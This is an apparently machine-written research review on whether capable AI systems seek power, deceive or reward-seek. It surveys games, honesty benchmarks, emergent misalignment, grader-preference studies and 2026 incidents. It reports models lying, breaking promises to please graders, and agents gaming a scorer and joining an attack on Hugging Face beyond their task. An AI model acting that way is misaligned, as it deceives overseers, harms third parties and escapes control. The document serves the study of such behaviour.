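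Gallow grants the assumption of random desires but does not find the general tendency to acquire resources or technology that Bostrom expected. In his analysis, a rational agent with random desires leans toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and allow it more choices later. In his example of the last tendency, an agent is offered a prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are 100 prizes and the agent ranks them at random, the first will be its favorite only once in 100 cases, so it will nearly always wait. This preference for options involves no resources and no control over anybody.

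Even the tendency to preserve desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that being rational about means does not require an agent to keep its goals.

The critics are right that the theorems don't show how likely a real system is to seek power. But their criticism doesn't refute Russell's basic point that a system can have a reason to dominate without having a drive to, since one clear case is enough to establish that. Whether a particular system has such a reason depends on its goals and on what it can get away with.

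### Why one person has less reason to seek power

If power is so useful, we might expect intelligent people to want much more of it than others do, because they should be better at seeing what it could do for them, but they want only slightly more. The situation of any individual human explains most of this mismatch, so it is weaker evidence against Russell than it seems.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks when the usefulness of power helps to predict behavior. He finds that many choices can't be ranked by how much power they give, because different goals call for different kinds of power. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants to be able to prevent the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants to make the few excellent ones more likely. But being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would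 serve almost any goal. The usefulness of power is therefore most helpful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-total power. Tarsney thinks it may help relatively little in a world like ours, where nobody can get close to that.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Let S be the value of succeeding in a bid for power, F the value of failing and Q the value of not trying. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than

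(Q - F)/(S - F)

A woman deciding whether to try to seize control of her country might value success at 1, failure and prison at 0, and the quiet life she already has at 0.7. She should then try only if her chance of success is above 70%. If an average person's chance is one in ten million, a genius's may be ten times higher, but one in a million is still far below 70%, so neither has a good reason to try.

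An AI system's goal might be almost entirely unmet unless it gains power, so that not trying is worth only 0.1. It should then try if its chance of success is above 10%, which could easily be the case if it is also much more capable than everyone who might stop it. These numbers are invented, but they show that a machine can have a strong reason to seek power even when the same reasoning gives a person none.

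The cleverest person alive still needs sleep and can't make copies of herself, and a few ordinary people can usually overpower her. Differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the advantage of large numbers. The correlation between intelligence and wanting power would therefore be weak even if Russell were right about machines, so a weak correlation isn't evidence against him.

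Most people would not disempower humanity even if they could, because they care about at least some of the people in it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state, too, can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. A machine could also seek power only up to a point, but whether it does depends on what else it values.

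### Elephants, orangutans and people

Zador and LeCun suggest that people associate intelligence with dominance because of the species we are. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the males occasionally fight over females. LeCun has also pointed out that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves all have a drive to dominate, although they differ greatly in intelligence.

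These examples suggest that a drive to dominate depends more on a species' way of life than on its intelligence. The comparison between male and female elephants is especially useful, since nobody thinks the males fight more because they are cleverer. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. But a handful of species that they chose themselves is weak evidence for a general rule, and LeCun sometimes simplifies the argument further. He told TIME that orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody, which doesn't fit well with the fighting males in his own article.

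In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that primates became intelligent largely to deal with one another, since a rival who makes plans is harder to predict than a fruit tree. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed this idea, known as the social intelligence hypothesis, in their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which drew attention to deception and changing alliances among monkeys and apes. If the hypothesis is correct, intelligence and skill at competing for rank may have evolved together in our ancestors because the same social life favored both.

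The hypothesis fits Zador and LeCun's argument rather well, because a machine with a different history could have the intelligence without the rivalry. Orangutans are harder for it to explain, since they are highly intelligent but mostly solitary. The hypothesis concerns how whole species became intelligent, so it doesn't predict that the cleverest chimpanzee in a group will be the most domineering. Likewise, the correlations found among humans don't explain why humans are cleverer than baboons.

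In the exchange with Russell, LeCun used orangutans to argue that reasons for seeking power as a means are weak compared with built-in drives. If those reasons were strong, he asked, why don't orangutans dominate? He gave a good answer himself in a later interview (Perrigo, *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*), saying that such a drive would be "completely useless to them". An animal that seldom meets others of its kind gains little by outranking them. Male elephants do gain from outranking others, and they fight. On this account, animals seek dominance when it is useful to them, which is also what Russell expects of machines.

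Natural selection turned some useful behaviors into drives, so a young male elephant doesn't have to work out why winning fights will help him have offspring. AI systems did not evolve, but training also strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. If gaining control often helped a system score well, training could produce a tendency to seek control without anybody intending it.

Perrigo gave LeCun a different answer, that the urge to dominate is why humans are the dominant species and orangutans are not. This is probably too simple. People have destroyed a great deal of orangutan habitat to produce palm oil, and the orangutans could not stop them. Hardly any of those people did it because they wanted to dominate orangutans. A species can therefore lose control of its future to a more capable one that has no interest in dominating it.

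### What people and machines would have to share

We can use the human findings to predict how much a capable AI system will want power only if people and machines are alike in several respects.

First, researchers would have to be measuring the same thing in people and in AI systems. A person who says she feels confident when directing others is drawing on experience of doing so. A language model may produce the same sentence because similar sentences are common in its training data, and its answer might not predict what it does when it can direct someone.

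The argument also assumes that more capable machines differ from simpler ones mainly in ability, as cleverer people do from other people. A bright child and her less able brother have similar drives and much the same upbringing. But when developers make an AI system more capable, they often change its training, which can also change its goals. The more capable system may therefore be a different kind of agent from the old one.

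For the argument to hold, machines would also need something like ordinary human restraint. Most people care about others to some extent, feel bad about betraying them and are content with far less than total control. The weak human correlation describes what intelligence does in people who already have these attitudes, so we can't infer from it what intelligence would do in a system without them. Developers may manage to produce similar attitudes in machines, and training on human writing might help, but the correlation doesn't show that they will succeed.

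The last requirement is that AI systems face a balance of power like the one people face. Every person in the human studies lived among others of roughly equal strength who could refuse to cooperate or fight back. Today's AI systems are in a similar position in some ways, because they depend on people for electricity, hardware and permission to run. But more capable systems could do more for themselves, so they would need people less and be harder to stop. This makes the human evidence least informative about the most capable systems, which are the ones people worry about most.

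## Personality tests and economic games given to language models

Researchers have given language models many of the questionnaires and games that psychologists use with people. Models usually describe themselves on the questionnaires as less manipulative than the average person, but these descriptions barely predict what they do. Games and honesty tests are more informative because they record choices. Their results often depend more on who developed the model than on how capable it is, and more capable models are not consistently more or less cooperative, honest or power-seeking.

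### Dark triad scores

Researchers usually give a model a questionnaire by sending it one statement at a time with a rating scale and asking for a number. A model's answers are partly random, so careful researchers ask each question many times and average the results.

Early models mostly gave reassuring answers. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) found that all but one of the tested models scored below the human norm for Machiavellianism. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) compared models with 7,863 people on the Short Dark Triad, and the two lowest-scoring models, GPT-4 and Mixtral, were below the human average. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), ordinary models averaged 2.73 for Machiavellianism, 2.65 for narcissism and 2.16 for psychopathy, on a scale where 1 means "disagree" and 5 means "agree".

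Some questionnaire statements make little sense for a language model. *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models* (2022) includes statements about being embarrassed by compliments and about it being unwise to tell one's secrets. A model that agrees with the statement about secrets may only be repeating common advice. The questionnaires and their scoring rules are widely published, so they are probably in the training data, and a model may have learned which answers psychologists count as Machiavellian.

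Models also tend to give answers that make them look good. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found this in a wide range of models, and a later review describes the bias as growing with capability. That alone could make more capable models look less Machiavellian. If Machiavellianism is unrelated to capability, but the favorable shading of answers varies as much as the trait and correlates with capability at .5, the earlier formula for favorable self-descriptions gives a measured correlation between capability and Machiavellianism of about -.35.

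In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models play characters with known personalities and choose between equally flattering statements. This made the models' bias towards socially desirable answers much weaker, and the answers still mostly matched the characters.

Questionnaires on quite different subjects partly measure the same thing in models. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in their scores. Models at one end readily agreed with statements about feelings and bodily sensations. Models at the other end gave more socially approved answers, though this only partly explains the dimension. Scores on a six-trait questionnaire that includes Honesty-Humility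 correlated with the dimension at .93, ignoring the sign. A model's apparent honesty or empathy may therefore depend largely on whether its developer trained it to talk as if it had an inner life.

Closely related models can also score very differently on this dimension. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored -10.34, the lowest in a range that extended up to 8.05.

A test has measurement invariance if its questions measure the same thing in different groups. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) explains that comparing two groups' scores is valid only if the test has this property. One check is whether the same answers correlate in both groups. According to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), two studies of personality tests found that models' answers formed arbitrary groupings that didn't match the human ones. We therefore can't tell from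 a Machiavellianism score of 2.7 whether a model is more or less manipulative than a person with the same score.

### Self-descriptions and behavior

A questionnaire could still be useful if it predicted what models do. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' answers about their personality and self-control with their behavior in tasks adapted from psychology. One task was a card game in which models could take risks for a higher score. In another, they answered a moral dilemma, were told that the user disagreed, and could then keep or change their answer.

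Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would predict, which is hardly better than chance. The largest models did somewhat better: 64% of associations were in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model. Only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

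Han and colleagues also instructed models to be agreeable. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable but were hardly any more likely to give in to a user who disagreed with them.

These results might only show that human traits are the wrong ones to ask about. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers. He gave them to 25 models and had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at .09 on average. In people, by comparison, the dark factor correlates at .34 with cheating on a coin toss.

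Caution is a good example of the problem because the raters agreed fairly well about which models were cautious. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less cautious than average, but human raters put it almost two standard deviations above average. Self-descriptions were more accurate for wordiness (.40), though with only 25 models that could be chance.

Contreras also had AI models rate the writing. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness to users correlated at .53 with the AI ratings but only .18 with the human ratings. Researchers who check a model's self-description against another model's opinion could therefore judge it accurate when people would disagree.

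### Reasoning models in games played once

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They are usually better at mathematics and programming than models that answer directly. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared the two kinds of model in games played once.

In their public goods game, each of four players can keep 100 points or contribute them to a pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the players. A contributor gets back only 50 of her 100 points, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives 200. Each model played each game 100 times.

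| Model answering directly → reasoning model | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in the public goods game | Share given away in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

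*Results from Li and Shirado.*

Every reasoning model was less generous than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude nearly always cooperated, with or without reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even when it answered directly.

Reasoning may not be the only cause. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that the two kinds of model also differ in training data, size and safety training. Li and Shirado dealt with these differences by testing GPT-4o alone. It contributed in 96% of public goods games when it answered directly, but in 33% when they made it work through 15 steps first. They had not told it to maximize its own points, yet in one trial its steps ended with a reminder to protect its self-interest.

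The reasoning models were not generally more hostile. In one game, a player could give up points to punish someone who had taken points from a third person. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and o1 only 59%. Both this result and o1's low contributions are consistent with o1 playing to maximize its own points.

People in one-round prisoner's dilemmas cooperate about 37% of the time, so GPT-4o was far more cooperative than people and o1 was less so.

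### Reasoning models in repeated games

Proto and colleagues found that students who reasoned better cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players had a reason to think about later rounds. Players in these one-round games have no such reason. Even when researchers repeat the games with models, the payoffs usually make defection more tempting than it was for the students.

| Game | Players | Length | Chance of another round needed for cooperation to pay |
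|---|---|---|---|
| Proto and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, with students | 2 | 75% chance of another round | 8% |
| Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma | 2 | One round | 50% |
| Li and Shirado's public goods game | 4 | One round | 33% |
| Public goods game with rewards and punishments | 7 | 15 rounds | 56% |
| Ten-round prisoner's dilemma | 2 | Ten rounds, announced in advance | 50% |

*The last column applies the formula (T - R)/(T - P) to each game's payoffs, as if the game could continue indefinitely. The seven-player figure assumes a single group and leaves out rewards and punishments.*

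The seven-player game comes from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute to a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Before contributing, each copy chose between a group in which members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group in which they couldn't.

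The four models that answered directly contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of them ever gave five or fewer. People in the experiment that the game was based on contributed an average of 18.3. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 and gave five or fewer 69% of the time.

This behavior wasn't shrewdly selfish, because copies of o1-mini earned an average of 39.8 tokens per round, slightly less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had ever contributed. Copies of GPT-4o earned 48.1.

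More reasoning also didn't always mean smaller contributions. The average contribution from o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting to 11.1 at the middle setting and 12.6 at the highest. But the researchers ran the highest setting only once, and 30% of contributions in that run were still five tokens or fewer.

Some reasoning models may defect because they treat each round as if it were the only one. *SODE* (2026) found that such models often calculated the payoff for a single turn. When the researchers presented the game as a long-term relationship, a reasoning model's cooperation with a generous partner was higher and steadier.

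In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Many of these models are newer than those in the 2025 experiments. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

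Affonso found that cooperation changed in opposite directions at different companies. It rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its smaller ones about 40%. Different opponents could explain some of this difference, because the smaller models also played against other models, while the larger ones faced only simple programmed strategies.

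Overall cooperation rates can hide different patterns of play, and perhaps different motives. In a game with a known length of ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, like a player who cooperates only while defection can still be punished. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people. That looks more like a preference for cooperating, although Affonso notes that the model may not have applied the usual reasoning about final rounds.

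*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested whether models help one another when they lose nothing by helping. Across eight models, general capability correlated at .16 with how well groups of identical copies did. Copies of o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while copies of the more capable o3 achieved only 17%. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about -.61 to .78, so the true relation could be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive.

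### Honesty and capability

Tests of honesty often measure knowledge instead. A model that knows more will make fewer false statements, even if it is just as willing to contradict what it knows. An early alternative, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan and colleagues, 2023), measures how AI agents trade rewards against ethical behavior in games. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) says that game-like tests of this kind don't measure lying directly.

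Ren and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, which they infer from its answers to neutral questions. For example, a model may consistently give the US poverty rate in 2020 as 11.4%. The researchers then put it in a situation where another figure would be more convenient, such as writing a press statement, and check whether its answer changes. If its neutral answers are inconsistent, they treat it as having no belief and don't count its statement as a lie.

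Lying was common in the 1,500 examples, with rates among ten well-known models ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing tended to be more accurate (a correlation of .87) but less honest (-.60).

The scoring may exaggerate the decline in honesty, because a model without consistent beliefs can't lie by this definition. Suppose two models each contradict 40% of their beliefs, but the smaller one has a consistent belief in 60% of the examples and the larger one in 90%. Their lie rates will be 24% and 36%, although they are equally willing to lie. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often. In some examples, the user also requests text that could mislead the public, so a lie may reflect obedience.

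Newer models can be at least as honest as older ones. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a monitoring system labeled about 64% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to MASK prompts as deceptive, compared with 31% of those from the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The relation between capability and deception can change direction with the type of task. *DecepEval* (2026) gave AI agents inducements to deceive. More capable models generally deceived less in tasks that involved using software tools, but tended slightly to deceive more in coding tasks. In long tasks, deception rates were often close to 100%, so capability made little visible difference. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had similar rates despite their different capabilities, and Claude models deceived more than GPT models of similar coding ability.

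Weak models can also look dishonest because they fail more. *LH-Deception* (2025) found that models that needed more rounds to finish their tasks had higher deception rates (a correlation of .72). An agent that succeeds on the first attempt has no failure to cover up and fewer chances to deceive.

Newer models do better on tests that require them to mislead someone, but *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the researchers supply the goal in such tests. A high score shows that a model can deceive when given a reason, but not that it would deceive without one.

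### Power-seeking and other misconduct

Direct tests of power-seeking have found little of it in ordinary work. In *SysAdmin* (2026), leading models managed computer systems and had opportunities to take more control than they needed. An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks, and the figure fell after the researchers corrected for the judge's errors.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how often models used dangerous tools when they had the chance. In standard tests, o3 used them 2.2% of the time and o4-mini 7.8%, but even models with such low rates reached as much as 59.3% under pressure. General capability was largely unrelated to how often models used the dangerous tools.

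The most careful comparison is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. It draws on over 600,000 responses from 23 models in 11 simulated settings. In one setting, a model sorting a chief executive's messages could hide a recommendation to discontinue the AI. The researchers varied 12 features of the settings. Six of these should matter to a strategic agent, such as whether someone was threatening to replace the AI.

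If more capable models misbehaved more strategically, those six features should have affected their behavior more. The researchers found no clear trend in either direction. More capable models did respond more strongly to a conflict between their goals and people's, but sometimes for a harmless reason. In one setting, recent Claude models counted as misbehaving when they asked the user for clarification instead of sending a requested email.

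The models behaved much the same whether or not the misconduct would achieve anything. This is some evidence against the kind of power-seeking Russell worries about, since an agent that seeks power as a means should care whether its plan will work. But the researchers indicated rather subtly whether the misconduct would succeed, and the models may have missed it.

### Why a correlation across models is different

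Participants in most human studies had separate upbringings, but models come in families that share data, training methods and sometimes most of their code. Ren and colleagues' 27 models belonged to five families. If the models were 27 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of -.60 would run from roughly -.80 to -.28. If the models in each family were so alike that a family counted as one case, the interval would run from -.97 to .60, and we would learn almost nothing from it. The correct interval is probably somewhere between these two.

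Which developers' models a study includes can also create or reverse a correlation, as the choice of prisons could in Michels's pooled data. In Affonso's results, newer models would appear to cooperate more if the sample were mostly Google's models, and less if it were mostly OpenAI's small models.

Safety training is harder to separate from capability. Companies usually change both at once, and they may try hardest to correct the faults of the models they expect most people to use. If more capable models tended to deceive more, but better safety training exactly offset this, the correlation between capability and deception would be zero. It would become positive if companies stopped improving the training.

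Finally, capability can affect test results. Among the models whose reasoning Järviniemi and colleagues could read, recent Claude models were the most likely to remark that they were being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would look safer as it got better at recognizing tests, even if its behavior with real users stayed the same.

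## How training shapes the dispositions of more capable models

Models from two companies differ in so many ways that comparing them rarely explains why one is more honest than the other. Researchers can learn more by following a single model through its training, or by training copies of it differently. Such experiments suggest that models pick up dispositions by imitating human writing and through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is more closely tied to capability, because developers use it to make models better at programming and other difficult tasks. The same training can also change the models' dispositions.

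### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't tell the user. Afterwards the model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by saying that AIs should enslave people. On a selected set of questions, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

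In another version of the experiment, the users in the examples gave a good reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class. The bad behavior didn't spread, although the code was just as insecure. The model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's character.

To predict human writing, a network has to learn that a character who does one kind of harm will often do others. Training it to sabotage code may therefore make it write like a generally malicious character, because this is a smaller change than learning to be malicious only when writing code.

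In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this. They looked at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. The activations on a test question before the narrow training helped predict how badly the model would answer that question afterwards, so the training seems to build partly on patterns already in the model. The training also changed the activations in similar ways on the training examples and on the unrelated test questions.

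The misbehavior was much worse on some questions than on others. Zhang and colleagues varied the training schedule to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, but had no clear success.

### Trait directions and the dark factor

Researchers can also look for character traits inside a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a method called persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. An automated procedure collects activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that don't, then calculates

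v = average activations with the trait - average activations without it

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations while it answers strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Developers can also monitor how far a model's activations lie along v to detect changes in its character. Later researchers extracted ten such directions, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and found that they could combine the directions.

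Training a model on one trait could also change another if the directions that represent the two traits in its activations point partly the same way. If two directions are 60 degrees apart, moving the activations one unit along the first also moves them half a unit along the second, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. If the directions for sabotage and hostility were that close, training a model to sabotage code would make it more hostile too.

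A model that learns one kind of bad behavior tends to show others. This pattern looks a lot like D, the dark factor that human dark traits share.

But D summarizes observed differences between people, whereas emergent misalignment is a change that training causes in a single model. The correlations behind D don't imply that a kind programmer who spent a month writing insecure code would start to enjoy other people's pain.

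The model may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of people, including fictional ones. Villains in novels often have all the dark traits at once, while in real people these traits are only partly correlated. A model that imitates such villains could show a stronger dark factor than people do, and for largely different reasons.

The content also differs, because D is about pursuing one's own gain at others' expense, and a model that tells a stranger to do something dangerous gains nothing by it. Its behavior looks more like exaggerated malice than exploitation. A better test of the likeness would have such a model divide money with a stranger, or report the result of a private coin toss, and check whether it took more than its share.

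### How a trait can spread without a reward

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form,

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

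The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to earn higher rewards, whether the trait causes the higher rewards or just tends to occur in the same outputs as something that does. Soubki and colleagues call the second case hitchhiking.

Suppose a model writes many solutions to programming problems, and in 20% of them it comments on what the automatic tests will check. These solutions pass 60% of the time and the others 50%, so the average pass rate is 52%. If a training step makes each kind of solution more common in proportion to its pass rate, the share with such comments rises by

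(.20 × .80 × .10) / .52 ≈ .03

or from 20% to 23%. If the pass rates stay the same, the share will be 61% after ten steps and 91% after twenty, even though nobody asked for the comments. Real training is more complicated than this, but Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in the language models they trained.

By the same equation, training would make a model more domineering only if its domineering outputs tended to score higher than its other outputs.

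A trait's starting frequency also matters. If only 2% of the solutions had included comments about the tests, the share after ten steps would be 11% instead of 61%. A trait that never appears can't spread. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, uses a toy model to illustrate this "rich-get-richer" effect. Training a model to imitate human writing can therefore affect its later character by supplying the tendencies that reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens.

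### Learning to please the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automatic process called the grader scores the model's outputs. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The second tendency is called reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models followed the grader's preferences or users' preferences by changing what the models believed those preferences were. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and that users preferred single ones, while the other learned the reverse. If the copies then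 used different quotation marks, the researchers could see whose preference each was following.

The documents had to cover both parties because, in early tests, models that learned only one party's preference tended to assume that the other shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the task instructions, because a capable model might recognize such a statement as a test.

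The researchers applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. For each stage, they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later stages sided more strongly with the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over EU law. Preferences among those three changed much less. On two of the four main sets of tasks, however, the evidence that preference for the grader increased was mixed.

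Højmark and colleagues then gave the model a moral choice. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Some copies believed that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others believed the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
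|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

*Results from Højmark and colleagues.*

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about two in the early stage and about 68 in the late stage. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

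The late model was less honest than the early model in some conditions, but it broke its promise less often when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Training had made its honesty depend more on what it expected to be rewarded. A single honesty score would not show this, and could make the late model look better or worse than the early one depending on what it believed about the test.

Training that leads models to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had trained two models in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one feature of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence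 that training models to cheat can make them misbehave on unrelated questions. Reinforcement learning may therefore cause misbehavior to spread beyond the training task, as it did when Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of insecure code.

Højmark and colleagues found that the increase in the o3 results was not explained by later versions being better at absorbing the documents. If it were, the model should also have become more sensitive to the other parties' preferences, and it mostly didn't. They also examined several other explanations, and none accounted for the increase.

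The results still come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce them with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a smaller project, done during a training course, and Olmo's training differs from o3's, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without making it noticeably more reward-seeking.

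Reward-seeking is different from wanting power over people. Schoen, of Apollo Research, observes that the grader in models' reasoning doesn't seem to be a person or any other human authority. A reward-seeking model behaves more like a student who cares only about the exam than one who wants to run the school, but such a student may still have a reason to steal the answer key. Similarly, a model that seeks reward for its own sake could try to take control of how it is scored. One that seeks reward as a means to something else could stop behaving well once the grader could no longer affect it. Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish between the two.

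### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies, such as seeking reward, that work in many environments (types of task, each with its own way of scoring).

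A simplified calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose each environment has a trick that works only there, and the model tries it in 1 of every 100 attempts. In 1 of every 1,000 attempts, the model reasons about what the grader will reward, a strategy that works in every environment. Training strengthens either strategy whenever it works.

| 10,000 attempts in total | Times training strengthens each local trick | Times training strengthens reasoning about the grader |
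|---|---|---|
| One environment | 100 | 10 |
| 10 environments | 10 | 10 |
| 100 environments | 1 | 10 |

*Invented numbers.*

With one environment, the local trick gets ten times as much practice. With 100 environments, each trick gets hardly any, but reasoning about the grader gets as much as before, because what the model learns in one place helps in all the others. In this example, the general strategy has the advantage when

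number of environments > frequency of a local trick / frequency of the general strategy

so a general strategy that starts out ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL*, a separate analysis with its own toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. In that model, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start, and the variety required grows in a regular way as the starting frequency falls.

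The argument assumes that strengthening a strategy in one environment strengthens it in others. It also applies to any strategy that works in many environments, including ones that raise little concern, such as arithmetic and careful planning. Honesty could spread for the same reason if graders rewarded it consistently. Training in varied environments favors reward-seeking over honesty only to the extent that graders make mistakes a dishonest model can exploit, or that reasoning about graders is easier for the model than learning what people want.

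This gives a reason to expect capability and reward-seeking to rise together, since developers use more varied training to make models more widely capable. But the prediction is about a training method, so a developer who reached the same capability in another way might not get the same disposition.

### Motives in the 2026 incidents

AI agents broke into real organizations' systems several times in 2026. The largest case was the July attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were taking a cybersecurity test and should have been isolated from one another. Many had received tasks that a mistake had made impossible. They looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and about 700 joined the attack.

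METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that this was the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack, and that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined partly because they expected the information to be useful and partly because they tended to help their "peers".

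Little of this resembles dominance motivation. The agents sought access to other people's systems because they thought it would help them pass a test. Their interest in Hugging Face fell sharply after the attack failed to produce anything useful about the scorer, as we would expect if control was only a means of passing the test. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because many runs also ended at about that time.

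One agent did take charge of others. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those that agents gave one another while it was active. A person who did this would probably score high on a dominance questionnaire. But the agent's stated concern was practical, that too many agents were duplicating one another's work, and it doesn't suggest that the agent liked being in charge.

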